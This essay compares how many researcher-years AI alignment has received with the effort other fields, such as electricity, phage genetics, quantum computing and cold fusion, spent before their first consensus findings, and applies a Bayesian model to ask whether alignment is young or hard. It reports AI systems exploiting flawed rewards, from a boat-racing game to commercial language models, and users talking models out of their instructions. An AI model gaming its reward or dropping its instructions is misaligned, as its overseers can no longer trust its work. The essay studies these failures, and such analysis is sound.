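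In 2026, optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same experimental results. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that pretraining on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values, a point leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019. This could be a fifth consensus finding, but pessimists can accept it without becoming optimistic, because a system may understand what people value and still do something else.

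They disagree mainly about whether researchers will get to learn from failure. Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment can fail many times and people will still be fine, because AI progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky fears there won't be enough time to iterate. The record so far supports Garriga-Alonso on smoothness, but both men are predicting what happens after AI systems overtake people, and smooth progress before then doesn't show what will happen afterwards.

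Several people hold a more conditional view between these two positions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem, and that nobody has yet seen how present methods would perform on it.

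*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment isn't missing one clever idea. It expects many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following people's intent, and doesn't think researchers can leave the rest to AI. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is encouraged by how language models have turned out, but guesses that the job is only 10–20% done. Soares expects present successes to break at the sharp left turn. These views imply very different research plans, and no experiment on a 2026 model could get everyone who holds them to agree.

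### Two verdicts

On one view, alignment research has had consensus findings for several years. A consensus finding doesn't have to solve the field's largest problem, as with Franklin's account of the Leyden jar, which didn't end the arguments about electricity. The finding that AI systems exploit flawed rewards meets the same standard, and is supported by a fitted curve as well as examples.

The other view is that these findings don't address the central problem. Three of the four show how alignment or its tests can fail. The fourth is a method that works best where people can check the answers, so it stops helping at about the point that worried Good and Wiener. Franklin also offered an explanation, while alignment researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread and what reward hacking reveals about a system's aims.

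The first verdict is right about the definition, and alignment researchers do agree on some things. The second is right about what most critics of the field mean. Researchers can agree on a list of failures long before they agree on a remedy.

If reward exploitation counts as the first consensus finding, it dates from between the boat race in 2016 and the measured curves in 2022. In the central case, technical AI safety had received about 540 researcher-years by the end of 2016 and about 1,760 by the end of 2022, though the 2016 figure is probably too high. By the end of 2025, after about 3,100 researcher-years, there was still no consensus finding on aligning systems more capable than people.

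## How much effort had other fields spent by their first consensus findings?

Nobody seems to have counted the researcher-years that any field spent before its first consensus finding. A few modern fields have author counts from around that time, which suggest between about 130 and 1,000 researcher-years for three of them. For older fields, we have little more than dates. The huge engineering totals that people often compare with alignment come from a language model, and they mostly measure the effort of finishing a technology. The figure of 3,000 researcher-years for alignment is a rough estimate, but it rests on better records than most of the comparison figures.

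### Electricity before Franklin

In Kuhn's example, the point of consensus is fairly clear. A Leyden jar was a glass bottle with water or metal inside and a conductor outside, sometimes just the experimenter's hand. Franklin argued that charging the jar adds electrical fluid to the inner surface and drives an equal amount off the outer one, because the fluid can't pass through glass. This explained why the jar wouldn't charge unless the fluid on its outside had somewhere to go. He set out the idea in letters from 1747 onwards, published as a book in 1751. His main rival, the French lecturer Jean-Antoine Nollet, thought that rubbing a body excites electrical matter already inside it. Most electricians soon sided with Franklin and saw charge as something a body gains from elsewhere or loses.

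The start is harder to choose:

| Possible start | Event | Years to 1751 |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | William Gilbert publishes on amber and other substances that attract light objects when rubbed | 151 |
| About 1705 | Francis Hauksbee begins his electrical experiments in London | About 46 |
| 1729 | Stephen Gray finds that electricity can travel along a thread | 22 |
| 1745 | The Leyden jar | 6 |

Dating electrical research from 1600 has the same problem as dating alignment research from Wiener. The historian Wilson's *The Great Instauration of the Eighteenth Century* describes only minor advances in the seventeenth century and very little attention to electricity before 1700. Starting in about 1705 is fairer, and makes the field 46 years old at its first consensus finding.

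There is no reliable way to convert those 46 years into researcher-years. Kuhn names seven important experimenters: Hauksbee, Gray, Desaguliers, Du Fay, Nollet, Watson and Franklin. If all seven had worked full-time throughout, they would have put in 322 researcher-years. But Franklin ran a printing business, Watson was an apothecary and Hauksbee died in 1713, so the real figure for these seven is far lower. A total for the field would also have to include the experimenters Kuhn didn't name.

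J. L. Heilbron's book on the history of early electricity is the obvious place to look for the missing names. Wilson praises its immense detail and calls it the dominant account more than forty years after it came out, but criticizes it for fitting eighteenth-century work too neatly into the story of nineteenth-century science. If he is right, a headcount taken from the book would probably miss some people whose ideas led nowhere, who are common in a field without a paradigm. Even a complete list of names wouldn't show how much time each person spent on electricity.

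Counting papers doesn't solve this either. Kryzhanovsky analysed the articles on electricity in the Royal Society of London's *Philosophical Transactions* from 1665 to 1800, but that is only one journal, and Nollet and Du Fay worked in Paris. Converting articles to researcher-years would also be a guess, because the usual ratios come from modern university groups.

Reaching alignment's total of 3,000 researcher-years between 1705 and 1751 would have taken an average of 65 people studying electricity full-time. That seems very unlikely, since even the famous researchers had other jobs. So research on electricity probably took less labour than alignment has had, but nobody can say how much less.

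A stricter reader might choose a later endpoint for electricity. Heilbron reports in *Franklin’s physics* (1976) that Franklin's contemporaries called him the "Kepler of Electricity" and compared Alessandro Volta to Newton, which implies that the field's greatest achievement came after Franklin's work. Volta built the first source of continuous current in 1800, and using that date would make the calendar age 95 years.

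### The phage group and DNA

Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, suited geneticists because they are simple and multiply in under an hour. *Phage group*, an encyclopedia article, describes an informal network of biologists around Max Delbrück who all experimented on phages and contributed heavily to the origins of molecular biology. The network dates from about 1940.

A good candidate for its first consensus finding is that genes consist of DNA. Many biologists had expected them to be protein, since proteins are more varied. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase tested this on a phage, which is little more than DNA in a protein coat:

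1. They grew some phages with radioactive phosphorus, which goes into DNA, and others with radioactive sulphur, which goes into protein.
2. They let the phages infect bacteria.
3. They used a kitchen blender to shake the empty coats off the bacteria.
4. Most of the sulphur came off with the coats, while most of the phosphorus had entered the bacteria, which went on to produce new phages.

From 1940 to 1952 is 12 years, but the length depends on the choice of dates, though less than it did for electricity. Counting from 1917, when Félix d'Herelle started isolating phages, would make it 35 years. Wyatt (1972), in *When Does Information Become Knowledge?*, gives the generally accepted start of molecular biology as 1944, when Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA could carry a trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Wyatt considers the field established nine years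 later, in 1953, when Watson and Crick proposed the double helix.

Wyatt's title is the right question for dating a consensus, since the 1944 paper already contained much of the finding. But dating the finding from 1944 would cut the phage group's age at the time of the finding to four years and credit the result to a laboratory outside the group.

Sociologists usually get a headcount by studying the members of such a network and how it grew into a specialty, as Mullins did in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). But a membership list for an informal network isn't a count of FTEs, because some members spent most of their time on other organisms and some joined after a single summer course. People outside the network also did some of the relevant work. Avery's laboratory studied pneumonia bacteria, and the double helix depended on X-ray pictures from London.

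So there is no reliable total. The encyclopedia article names ten important members, including Delbrück. Ten people working for 12 years would make 120 researcher-years, although one of them, James Watson, was 12 years old in 1940 and could not have worked the whole period. A total of 3,000 would require an average of 250 full-time researchers, which is hard to believe of an informal network during and just after the war. A few hundred researcher-years seems more plausible, but this is a guess and is not included in the comparison table.

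A count of molecular biologists also depends heavily on what people called themselves. According to *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war europe*, historians usually trace the field's ideas to the 1930s, but it became a community with a professional identity only around 1960, when Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland got their first institutes for it. A roster of molecular biology organisations, compiled like McAleese's for AI safety, would have listed almost nobody in 1952. Alignment had an institute from the beginning, so its early researchers are unusually easy to find.

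### Counting authors until a field joins up

The best numbers come from research on co-authorship. Luís Bettencourt and David Kaiser, with several colleagues, collected the papers in a handful of modern fields and watched how the authors became connected. The fields include three from theoretical physics:

- Cosmological inflation is the theory that space expanded extremely fast in the early universe.
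- Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects that may have formed as the early universe cooled.
- String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings.

The main result comes from Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur's *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009), which linked two authors if they had ever published together in the field. Each field began as small, separate groups. As it developed, most of its authors ended up in one giant group, in which chains of co-authors connect all its members.

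An earlier version of the same work, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, explains how this happens. The number of co-authorship links grows faster than the number of authors:

links = *A* × authors^α

*A* and α are constants for each field. For inflation, α is 1.38, so doubling the number of authors raises the links per author by 2^0.38, or about 30%. Eventually there are enough links to connect most of the groups. If α is 1, a growing field adds more groups of the same kind, and they stay separate.

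*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) gives the number of authors in each field at the point where the groups join: 114 for inflation, 171 for quantum computing, 228 for cosmic strings and 915 for string theory. These counts include everyone who had published in the field by then, even those who had already left.

Authors aren't researcher-years, so the counts need one more step, which is to estimate how long each author had worked in the field. An epidemic model helps a little here. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treated a new idea as an infection and divided researchers into four classes. *S* is the number who could take up the idea, *E* the number who have met it and are still learning, *I* the number who publish on it, and *R* the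 number who have stopped. With *N* for the total:

d*S*/d*t* = Λ*N* − β*SI*/*N*

d*E*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − κ*E* − ρ*EI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = κ*E* + ρ*EI*/*N* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Λ is the rate at which the pool of potential researchers grows, β is how readily people pick up the idea from those who publish on it, and ρ accounts for further contact shortening the learning stage. The two useful numbers are 1/κ, the average time spent learning, and 1/γ, the average time spent publishing. The next table multiplies these times by the author counts, a calculation that isn't in any of the papers.

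| Field | Authors at joining | Years publishing | Publishing only | Years learning | Publishing and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 114 | 4.8, but capped at 2 | At most about 230 | 5.0 | Not used |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 0.85 | About 145 | 2.4 | About 560 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 | 0.58 | About 130 | 4.0 | About 1,040 |

The estimate for inflation needs a cap on years per author because the field joined up so early. Alan Guth proposed the theory in 1981, and the number of authors then grew almost linearly, to 3,410 by 2005. That is about 140 new authors a year, so the field probably passed 114 authors before the end of 1982, when the theory was less than two years old and nobody could have spent five years learning it.

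I wouldn't trust these figures beyond the nearest few hundred.

The calculation assumes that people worked on nothing else and that everyone had completed an average stint by the time the groups joined, so it overstates the effort of those who published. But it leaves out people who tried the subject and published nothing. The times are also uncertain, because Bettencourt and colleagues fitted them to data on whole fields up to the mid-2000s. Their model has many adjustable parameters, and for quantum computing they had to start the growth in potential researchers in 1990 to make it fit.

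These three fields are also among the smaller ones. The groups in sustainability science joined only after 6,285 authors had published, whereas those in research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, joined after 61. This hundredfold range doesn't suggest that groups join when a field reaches a particular size. Bettencourt and Kaiser also give figures for carbon nanotubes and bird flu, but their data for those two fields are inconsistent between studies. The earlier study has 25,464 nanotube authors up to 2005, and the later one has 4,190 up to 2011.

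### Why joining is not consensus

A single co-authored paper can join two groups that disagree about everything. Suppose 50 researchers believe one theory and 50 believe its rival, and each camp is already connected through co-authorship. If a member of one camp writes a paper with a member of the other, perhaps to design an experiment that each hopes will prove the other wrong, all 100 belong to a single network. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that real fields look rather like this around the time they join, with tight clusters of co-authors linked in a chain by weak connections.

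Until the late 1990s, inflation and cosmic strings were rival explanations of how the universe got its large-scale structure. About 15% of the authors who published on either theory also published on the other, so the two camps were well connected while the question was still open. Opinion moved towards inflation because of better measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and of distant exploding stars. Cosmic string researchers had joined into one network at 228 authors, but their theory still lost ground.

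String theory is an even clearer case. String theorists form a research community with shared concepts and methods, and arguably a paradigm, but no experiment has confirmed the theory. Physicists outside that community can still think the whole programme is mistaken.

Careers can also connect people without changing their minds. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdocs make many of these connections, since they move between institutions every few years and publish at each one. They add that becoming connected is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, because much larger collections, such as all US patents, can also become connected without being a single field.

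A field may not need a connected co-authorship network to reach its first consensus finding. Eighteenth-century electricity researchers mostly published alone, so a map of co-authorships in 1751 would not have shown a connected field around Franklin.

Quantum computing is the best case for linking the two. The idea dates from the late 1960s, and Richard Feynman showed in 1982 how quantum systems could compute. For years afterwards the field grew slightly, but its authors did not become more connected. In 1994, Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer far faster than any known method could on an ordinary one. Anyone with the right mathematics could check the result, and rival groups of engineers could accept it while disagreeing about how to build the machine.

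At about the same time, authors started connecting more densely and publishing more. Before 1994–95, new papers grew in step with new authors. Afterwards, doubling the number of new authors in a year went with about 2.6 times as many new papers. If papers are a fair measure of progress, that fits the idea that a researcher-year produces more once a field has a shared result. But in prion research, doubling the number of new authors went with only 1.7 times as many papers, even though work in the field won a Nobel Prize in 1997.

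Quantum computing reached its first consensus finding after 27 years, or 12 counting from Feynman, and probably a few hundred researcher-years. Of the successful fields here, it has the most usable combination of date, finding and author count.

Nobody appears to have tested when alignment's authors joined up. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors on safety and ethics papers, far more than most of these fields had when their authors joined up, so if alignment followed the same pattern, it must have happened early.

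### Steam engines and rockets

The largest numbers come from the forum post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, whose author asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the work behind two finished technologies. Neither estimate is a headcount, and both include engineers and inspectors as well as researchers.

For steam engines, the author tried to count only safety work, from the first ideas around 1700 until engines were reasonably safe around 1900. He estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, with the total at about 3,600 around 1870, 10,000 in the 1880s, and 27,000 in 1895 or later.

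Boiler inspectors account for two thirds of this, with an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 person-years between 1855 and 1900. The explanation given is 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, but that comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, more than twice the estimate. If the profession grew steadily from almost nothing to 500 to 1,500 inspectors by 1900, the total would be 11,250 to 33,750, which is closer, but the upper figure is still above 20,000.

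Inspectors also did a different job from researchers, visiting boilers and applying what engineers already knew. Leaving them out cuts the total to between 5,000 and 10,000, which is a better match for a count of alignment researchers. If alignment ever needs thousands of people to check deployed systems against an agreed standard, most of them shouldn't be counted in its research total either.

By about 1850, physicists had reached the first consensus finding, the first two laws of thermodynamics: energy is conserved, and heat doesn't flow from cold to hot by itself. On the post's timeline, that was before safety work had reached 3,600 person-years. Engineers had safety valves long before they had a theory of heat, since they could know that too much pressure bursts a boiler without agreeing on what heat is.

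For rocketry, Claude estimated 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years from 1903 to the end of the Apollo programme in 1972:

| Period | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1903–1945 | Early pioneers and theory | 250–350 |
| 1936–1945 | German V-2 missile | 3,000–5,250 |
| 1945–1960 | American missiles and engines | 86,000–113,000 |
| 1958–1972 | NASA and Apollo | 3.2–3.6 million |

NASA's share is about 97% of the total. By the time it existed, rocket engineers had agreed on the basics for decades. The oldest of those is the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

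speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

One man took a few years to work out that a rocket must start out about 7.4 times as heavy as it ends up to gain twice its exhaust speed. More than 86% of its starting weight therefore has to be propellant, which is why a Moon rocket is mostly fuel tank.

An equation nobody had tested in flight arguably wasn't a consensus finding, so a better date might be the 1940s, when the V-2 showed that a large liquid-fuelled rocket worked. The first two rows add up to 3,250 to 5,600 person-years by 1945. But the V-2 row includes only the part of the German programme that later helped the Americans, so the real effort was higher.

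Rocketry therefore needed a few researcher-years, several thousand or several million, depending on the finding. People who compare alignment with Apollo usually have the last figure in mind, but a Moon landing is a poor match for a first consensus finding. The post's author more sensibly asks where each technology stood when it had received as much work as alignment. He counted steam-engine safety people by the same rule he used for alignment, so his range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years for alignment is the fairer one to compare with his steam-engine count.

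Big scientific projects have the same drawback as Apollo. The commenter who contrasted Newton with Apollo also listed the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers between 1990 and 2003. If all of them had worked on it throughout, that would be 39,000 researcher-years. But biologists had agreed about DNA almost forty years before the project began.

### Fields without success

A list made up only of successes would make agreement look cheap and reliable. Three other cases help a little.

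**P versus NP** is the best-known open question in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose answers it can check quickly. A completed large sudoku is easy to check, but nobody has found a way to solve every large sudoku quickly. In 1971, Stephen Cook formally asked whether every problem in NP is also in P.

After 55 years there is no proof either way. The same forum post quotes Claude's estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, depending on how much neighbouring theory is counted. That averages 55 to 109 full-time researchers. The poster guessed that a solution might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, but called the guess arbitrary.

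Although P versus NP remains unsolved, research on it has produced consensus findings. In 1971, Cook showed that a fast method for solving one logic puzzle would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers accepted this almost at once and built on it, so the field had its first consensus finding within about a year. They have since proved, in one case under a standard assumption about cryptography, that three broad families of argument can't settle the question. An answer may still be thousands of person-years away.

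In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had achieved cold fusion, or nuclear fusion at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 871 papers on cold fusion by 1,637 authors up to 2005. The field's α, which measures how fast coauthor links grow relative to authors, was 0.99, so links per author did not rise as the field grew, and the separate groups of coauthors never joined.

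Cold fusion took between 870 and 1,740 researcher-years if each paper took one to two, the rate used earlier for AI safety. That may be too high, because many of the papers were short and hurried. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, studied cold fusion alongside polywater, a supposed new form of water from the 1960s that turned out to be impure ordinary water. His six warning signs include reliance on journals that publish brief reports quickly, rapid growth followed by decline, and work across several disciplines.

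Ackermann's signs are more useful in hindsight than at the time, because a successful field can also grow fast and draw people from several disciplines, and the decline shows only once it has happened. A field's authors failing to join into one network isn't a reliable warning either. Quantum computing's authors weren't becoming more connected before 1994, so in 1993 the field would have looked a lot like cold fusion. Bettencourt and colleagues remark that "pathological" fields seemingly never join, but they base this only on cold fusion, which they had already labelled pathological.

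Cold fusion led to a consensus of a kind. Most physicists agreed that nobody had shown the effect was real, but the people who stayed in the field did not share that view.

**Parapsychology.** Researchers have studied telepathy and similar claims in an organised way since at least 1882, when the Society for Psychical Research began in London. After 144 years they have no positive finding that sceptics accept. Without a sound count of its researchers, we can give the field's age but not its researcher-years.

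Even though it includes three failures, this list probably makes agreement look more common than it is, because all three are famous. A field that five people worked on for a decade and then dropped leaves no database behind.

### The cases side by side

The alignment rows use the central case, counted from 2001. Figures marked "model" are a language model's estimates. The rows for inflation and cosmic strings count effort up to when the authors joined into one network, which may have been before or after any consensus.

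| Case | Period | Result by the end | Years | People at the end | Researcher-years or person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 1705–1751 | Franklin's account of the Leyden jar | About 46 | No sound count | No sound count |
| Phage group | About 1940–1952 | Genes consist of DNA | 12 | No sound count | No sound count |
| Quantum computing | 1967–1994 | Fast factoring method | 27 | About 171 authors so far | About 145–560 |
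| Inflation | 1981 to about 1982 | Authors join up | 1–2 | 114 authors so far | At most about 230 |
| Cosmic strings | From 1976 | Authors join up | No sound date | 228 authors so far | About 130–1,040 |
| Steam-engine safety | 1700 to about 1850 | First two laws of thermodynamics | 150 | No sound count | Under 3,600 (model) |
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | Reasonably safe engines | 200 | No sound count | 15,000–30,000 (model) |
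| Rocketry | 1903–1945 | Large liquid-fuelled rocket | 42 | No sound count | 3,250–5,600 (model), too low for the V-2 |
| Rocketry | 1903–1972 | Moon landings | 69 | No sound count | 3.3–3.7 million (model) |
| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | Early agreed results, no solution | 55 | Average of 55–109 FTEs | 3,000–6,000 (model) |
| Cold fusion | 1989–2005 | None inside the field | 16 | 1,637 authors so far | About 870–1,740 |
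| Parapsychology | 1882–2026 | None that sceptics accept | 144 | No sound count | No sound count |
| Alignment, flawed rewards | 2001 to between 2016 and 2022 | AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards | 16–22 | About 110–340 FTEs | About 540–1,760 |
| Alignment, systems more capable than people | 2001–2025 | None yet | 25 | About 600 FTEs, perhaps 1,200 | About 3,000, with 2,000–6,000 plausible; 3,600–27,000 on the forum post's wider criteria |

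## Does the record point to a young field or a hard problem?

If alignment researchers disagree because their field is young, then as researcher-years add up, rival schools should accept more of each other's results and stop arguing over the same premises. If they disagree because the problem is hard, more work should produce more papers and better data, but the schools would stay divided on the central questions.

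The record so far points to some of both. Most of the findings that rival schools now accept date from 2016 or later, when far more people were working on alignment, which fits a young field. After all that work, opinions still differ widely about systems more capable than people, as they would if the problem were hard. But language models arrived at about the same time as most of the researchers, so better systems to study could have produced the new agreement even without the extra people.

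Experience doesn't seem to bring agreement either. Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Leike since at least 2017, and they disagree about whether researchers will have time to correct their mistakes. That counts a little against inexperience as the cause of the disagreement, though experienced researchers can disagree for decades if no experiment can prove either side wrong.

### A worked example

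Bayes' theorem can measure how strongly a lack of results favours one explanation over the other. Suppose that alignment has no consensus finding yet. Let *D* be the number of researcher-years a field needs to reach its first one, and *C* the number it has had so far. Then compare two kinds of field:

- An ordinary field needs between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years.
- A hard field needs between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

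Within each range, every factor of ten is equally likely, so an ordinary field is as likely to need 100 to 1,000 researcher-years as 1,000 to 10,000. These ranges are only illustrations. The ordinary range covers the 130 to 1,000 researcher-years that author counts suggest for three modern fields, but no data support the hard range.

The logarithmic scale is easier to justify. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considers tasks whose difficulty we don't know even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggests spreading our probabilities fairly smoothly over a logarithmic scale, with no more than about a 30% chance that the difficulty lies between *X* and 10*X*, for any *X*. Someone who initially thinks "ordinary" and "hard" equally likely puts 25% on each factor of ten from 100 to a million, which meets that condition.

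While *C* is between 100 and 10,000:

P(no finding yet, if ordinary) = (4 − log₁₀ *C*) ÷ 2

P(no finding yet, if hard) = 1

Alignment has had about 3,140 researcher-years since 2001, and the base-10 logarithm of 3,140 is about 3.5. The ordinary range ends at 10,000 researcher-years, whose logarithm is 4, and spans two factors of ten. An ordinary field would therefore have a (4 − 3.5) / 2 = 25% chance of still having no finding. A hard field would be certain to have none, so the evidence favours "hard" by 4 to 1.

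The result depends on which work counts:

| Researcher-years | Work counted | Chance that an ordinary field has no finding yet | Odds in favour of "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Agent foundations' share of 3,000 | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 750 | A quarter of 3,000 | 56% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1,950 | Central case since 2021, with language models to study | 35% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3,140 | Central case since 2001 | 25% | 4 to 1 |
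| 6,000 | Top of the plausible range | 11% | 9 to 1 |
| 10,000 | Middle of the 2026 forum post's range | 0% | "Ordinary" is impossible |

Odds of 4 to 1 are modest. Two heads in a row are four times as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, but most people would still assume the coin was fair, because two-headed coins are rare. Likewise, someone who started out thinking that one field in ten is hard should now give alignment a 31% chance of being hard, and someone who started at 50% should now be at 80%.

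If Wentworth is right that most of the field works on the wrong problems, the right ones may have had only a few dozen researcher-years (the top row). An ordinary field would have no results after so little work either. So a pessimist who dismisses most of the work as irrelevant can't also cite the lack of results as evidence that the relevant problems are hard.

The bottom row shouldn't be taken literally. It implies that alignment is certain to be hard once the field reaches 10,000 researcher-years, which the central case would do around the start of 2032 at 21% growth a year. That certainty comes from setting a sharp upper limit on what an ordinary field can need. With a gradual limit, the odds would keep rising but stay finite.

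Under the same model, someone who started with equal odds would see only a 12% chance that the next doubling of effort brings a first finding. A doubling takes about 3.6 years, so several more years of division are likely. If that happened, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

### Changing the ranges

Other ranges are just as easy to defend, and they give different odds in favour of "hard":

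| Change to the assumptions | After 1,950 researcher-years | After 3,140 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Ordinary fields need 10 to 10,000 | 4.2 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| Ordinary fields need 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.4 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Ordinary fields need 100 to 5,000, and hard ones more | 4.2 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| Ordinary fields need 100 to 100,000, and hard ones more | 1.8 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
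| Hard fields need 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 2.5 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Every number from 100 to 10,000 is equally likely for an ordinary field | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

Every row favours "hard" because the model defines hard fields as those that take longer to produce a finding. Any field still without a finding would get the same result. Only the size of the odds could be informative, and after 3,140 researcher-years the odds range from 1.4 to 8.4, depending on numbers that nobody can check.

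The logarithmic scale is also only a starting point for people who know nothing about how the work is organised. When Covid appeared, it was obvious that spending $2 million on a vaccine would achieve almost no more than spending $1 million, since neither sum could pay to distribute it to billions of people. Similarly, if we knew that alignment work had to happen in slow steps, one after another, total researcher-years would be the wrong input to the formula.

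Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, reached a similar conclusion without this arithmetic. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports Christiano's view that researchers' failure to solve many safety problems so far is little evidence about how hard those problems are. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also thinks people can either solve many algorithmic problems within 100 years or prove them impossible.

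Suppose we use his 100 years instead of researcher-years in the example, and a solvable problem is equally likely to be solved in any of those years. The chance of having no solution after 25 years is then 75%, which favours "impossible" over "solvable" by only 1.3 to 1. This calculation assumes that alignment resembles an algorithmic problem. It may not, because alignment researchers often can't say exactly what would count as a solution, as mathematicians usually can.

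### If alignment already has a finding

The result reverses if alignment has even one consensus finding. If the finding that AI systems exploit flawed rewards counts, it took between 540 and 1,760 researcher-years, which rules out "hard" in the original example. If hard fields can instead reach a finding in as few as 1,000 researcher-years, one made between 540 and 1,760 favours "ordinary" by about 3 to 1.

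Most people who call alignment hard wouldn't accept that, because they mean the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. They could insist that only a finding about those systems counts, but then they would be choosing one result in advance, and probably the hardest. The ordinary range wouldn't apply to that result, because a field's first consensus finding is whichever one its schools agree on first, which is usually one of the easier ones.

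Research on P versus NP shows how much that matters. The field had an agreed result within about a year, but the question it is named after has been open for 55 years. A fair test of alignment's central question would have to use the amount of work other fields put into their own hardest questions. By that measure, ordinary fields might need as many as 100,000 researcher-years, or even more, and the evidence for a hard problem would fall to about 2 to 1 or less.

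### Is the comparison with other fields fair?

Histories of science mostly describe fields that succeeded, which makes alignment look unusually slow. Suppose that half of all fields need more than 3,000 researcher-years to reach a first finding, but funders stop supporting them after 1,000. Historians would then write only about findings that took less than 1,000. Alignment would seem far outside the normal range, even though half of all fields would also have no finding after 3,000 researcher-years if they were funded for that long.

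People can also choose a comparison that supports the answer they want. Quantum computing makes alignment look hard, because it had a fast factoring method after perhaps 145 to 560 researcher-years, while the Moon landings make alignment look young. One remedy would be to choose the comparison fields before looking at their totals, for instance by taking only fields whose researchers couldn't yet experiment on what worried them most. Very few fields would qualify, and even fewer of those would have good headcounts.

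Better tools shift the comparison the other way. An alignment researcher has computers, instant access to other people's work and, increasingly, AI assistants, whereas Franklin had to wait weeks for letters to cross the Atlantic. If each researcher-year in alignment were worth three in an older field, alignment's total would be equivalent to about 9,400. The odds for "hard" would then rise to 77 to 1, mostly because that total is close to the sharp limit at 10,000. The correction should be smaller when comparing alignment with quantum computing, whose researchers also had computers, and for alignment's early years, when nobody had a general-purpose model to test.

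The objection most specific to alignment is that its researchers get a new kind of system to study every few years. By contrast, rubbed amber attracted light objects in Franklin's time just as it had in 1600, so people studying electricity could keep adding to what they knew about it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible situations by how advanced a technique they would require, and a new model may need a more advanced technique than the last one did. If it does, some of the earlier work loses its value and the field is partly young again.

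This is a reason to try 1,950 researcher-years in the example as well as 3,140. The record probably contains some evidence about how hard it is to align systems more capable than people, because reward exploitation carried over from a boat-racing game to commercial language models. Someone who thinks that only those systems count could discount the record further and argue that it contains almost no such evidence, because nobody has studied one.

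A new kind of system can remove old problems, too. Alignment researchers used to wonder how to program a machine to maximise the amount of diamond in a box if it had no concept of diamonds or boxes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, the 2026 forum post with the steam-engine and Apollo estimates, points out that people can now just ask a language model in English. The new problem is that users can very easily talk a model out of its instructions. Neither change came from accumulated years of alignment research.

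### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and works at Anthropic, drew a diagram that many people use to compare their opinions on how hard alignment is. Its horizontal axis runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP to impossible. His curve for Anthropic's opinion peaks between steam engine and Apollo and has a smaller peak near impossible.

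Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the same uncertainty into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are already largely enough to align advanced AI.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

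The company considers all three plausible and doesn't want to rely on just one. It also warns that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If that is right, growing agreement wouldn't show that the field's youth had been the problem, because researchers could increasingly agree about current models and then find that their methods fail on the next ones.

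People who use Olah's scale don't always mean the same thing by it. From trivial to Apollo, it could measure total effort in person-hours. Beyond Apollo, it seems to measure how much a problem depends on a new idea that money can't simply buy. P versus NP is to the right of Apollo on the scale, but it has had perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years of work, compared with more than three million for Apollo. A researcher who also puts alignment to the right of Apollo may therefore think it needs less labour than Apollo did.

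### Between steam engines and Apollo

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses the amount of work done so far to assess the lower part of the difficulty scale. It rules out "trivial" because the work has taken 25 years and thousands of person-years and is still unfinished. For the next two labels, it looks at where each label's technology stood after the same amount of work.

Steam-engine safety reached the bottom of his range for alignment by about 1870. Most of the detailed work remained, but people could see roughly what it would involve. He thinks only an optimist would put alignment even there, so alignment is probably harder.

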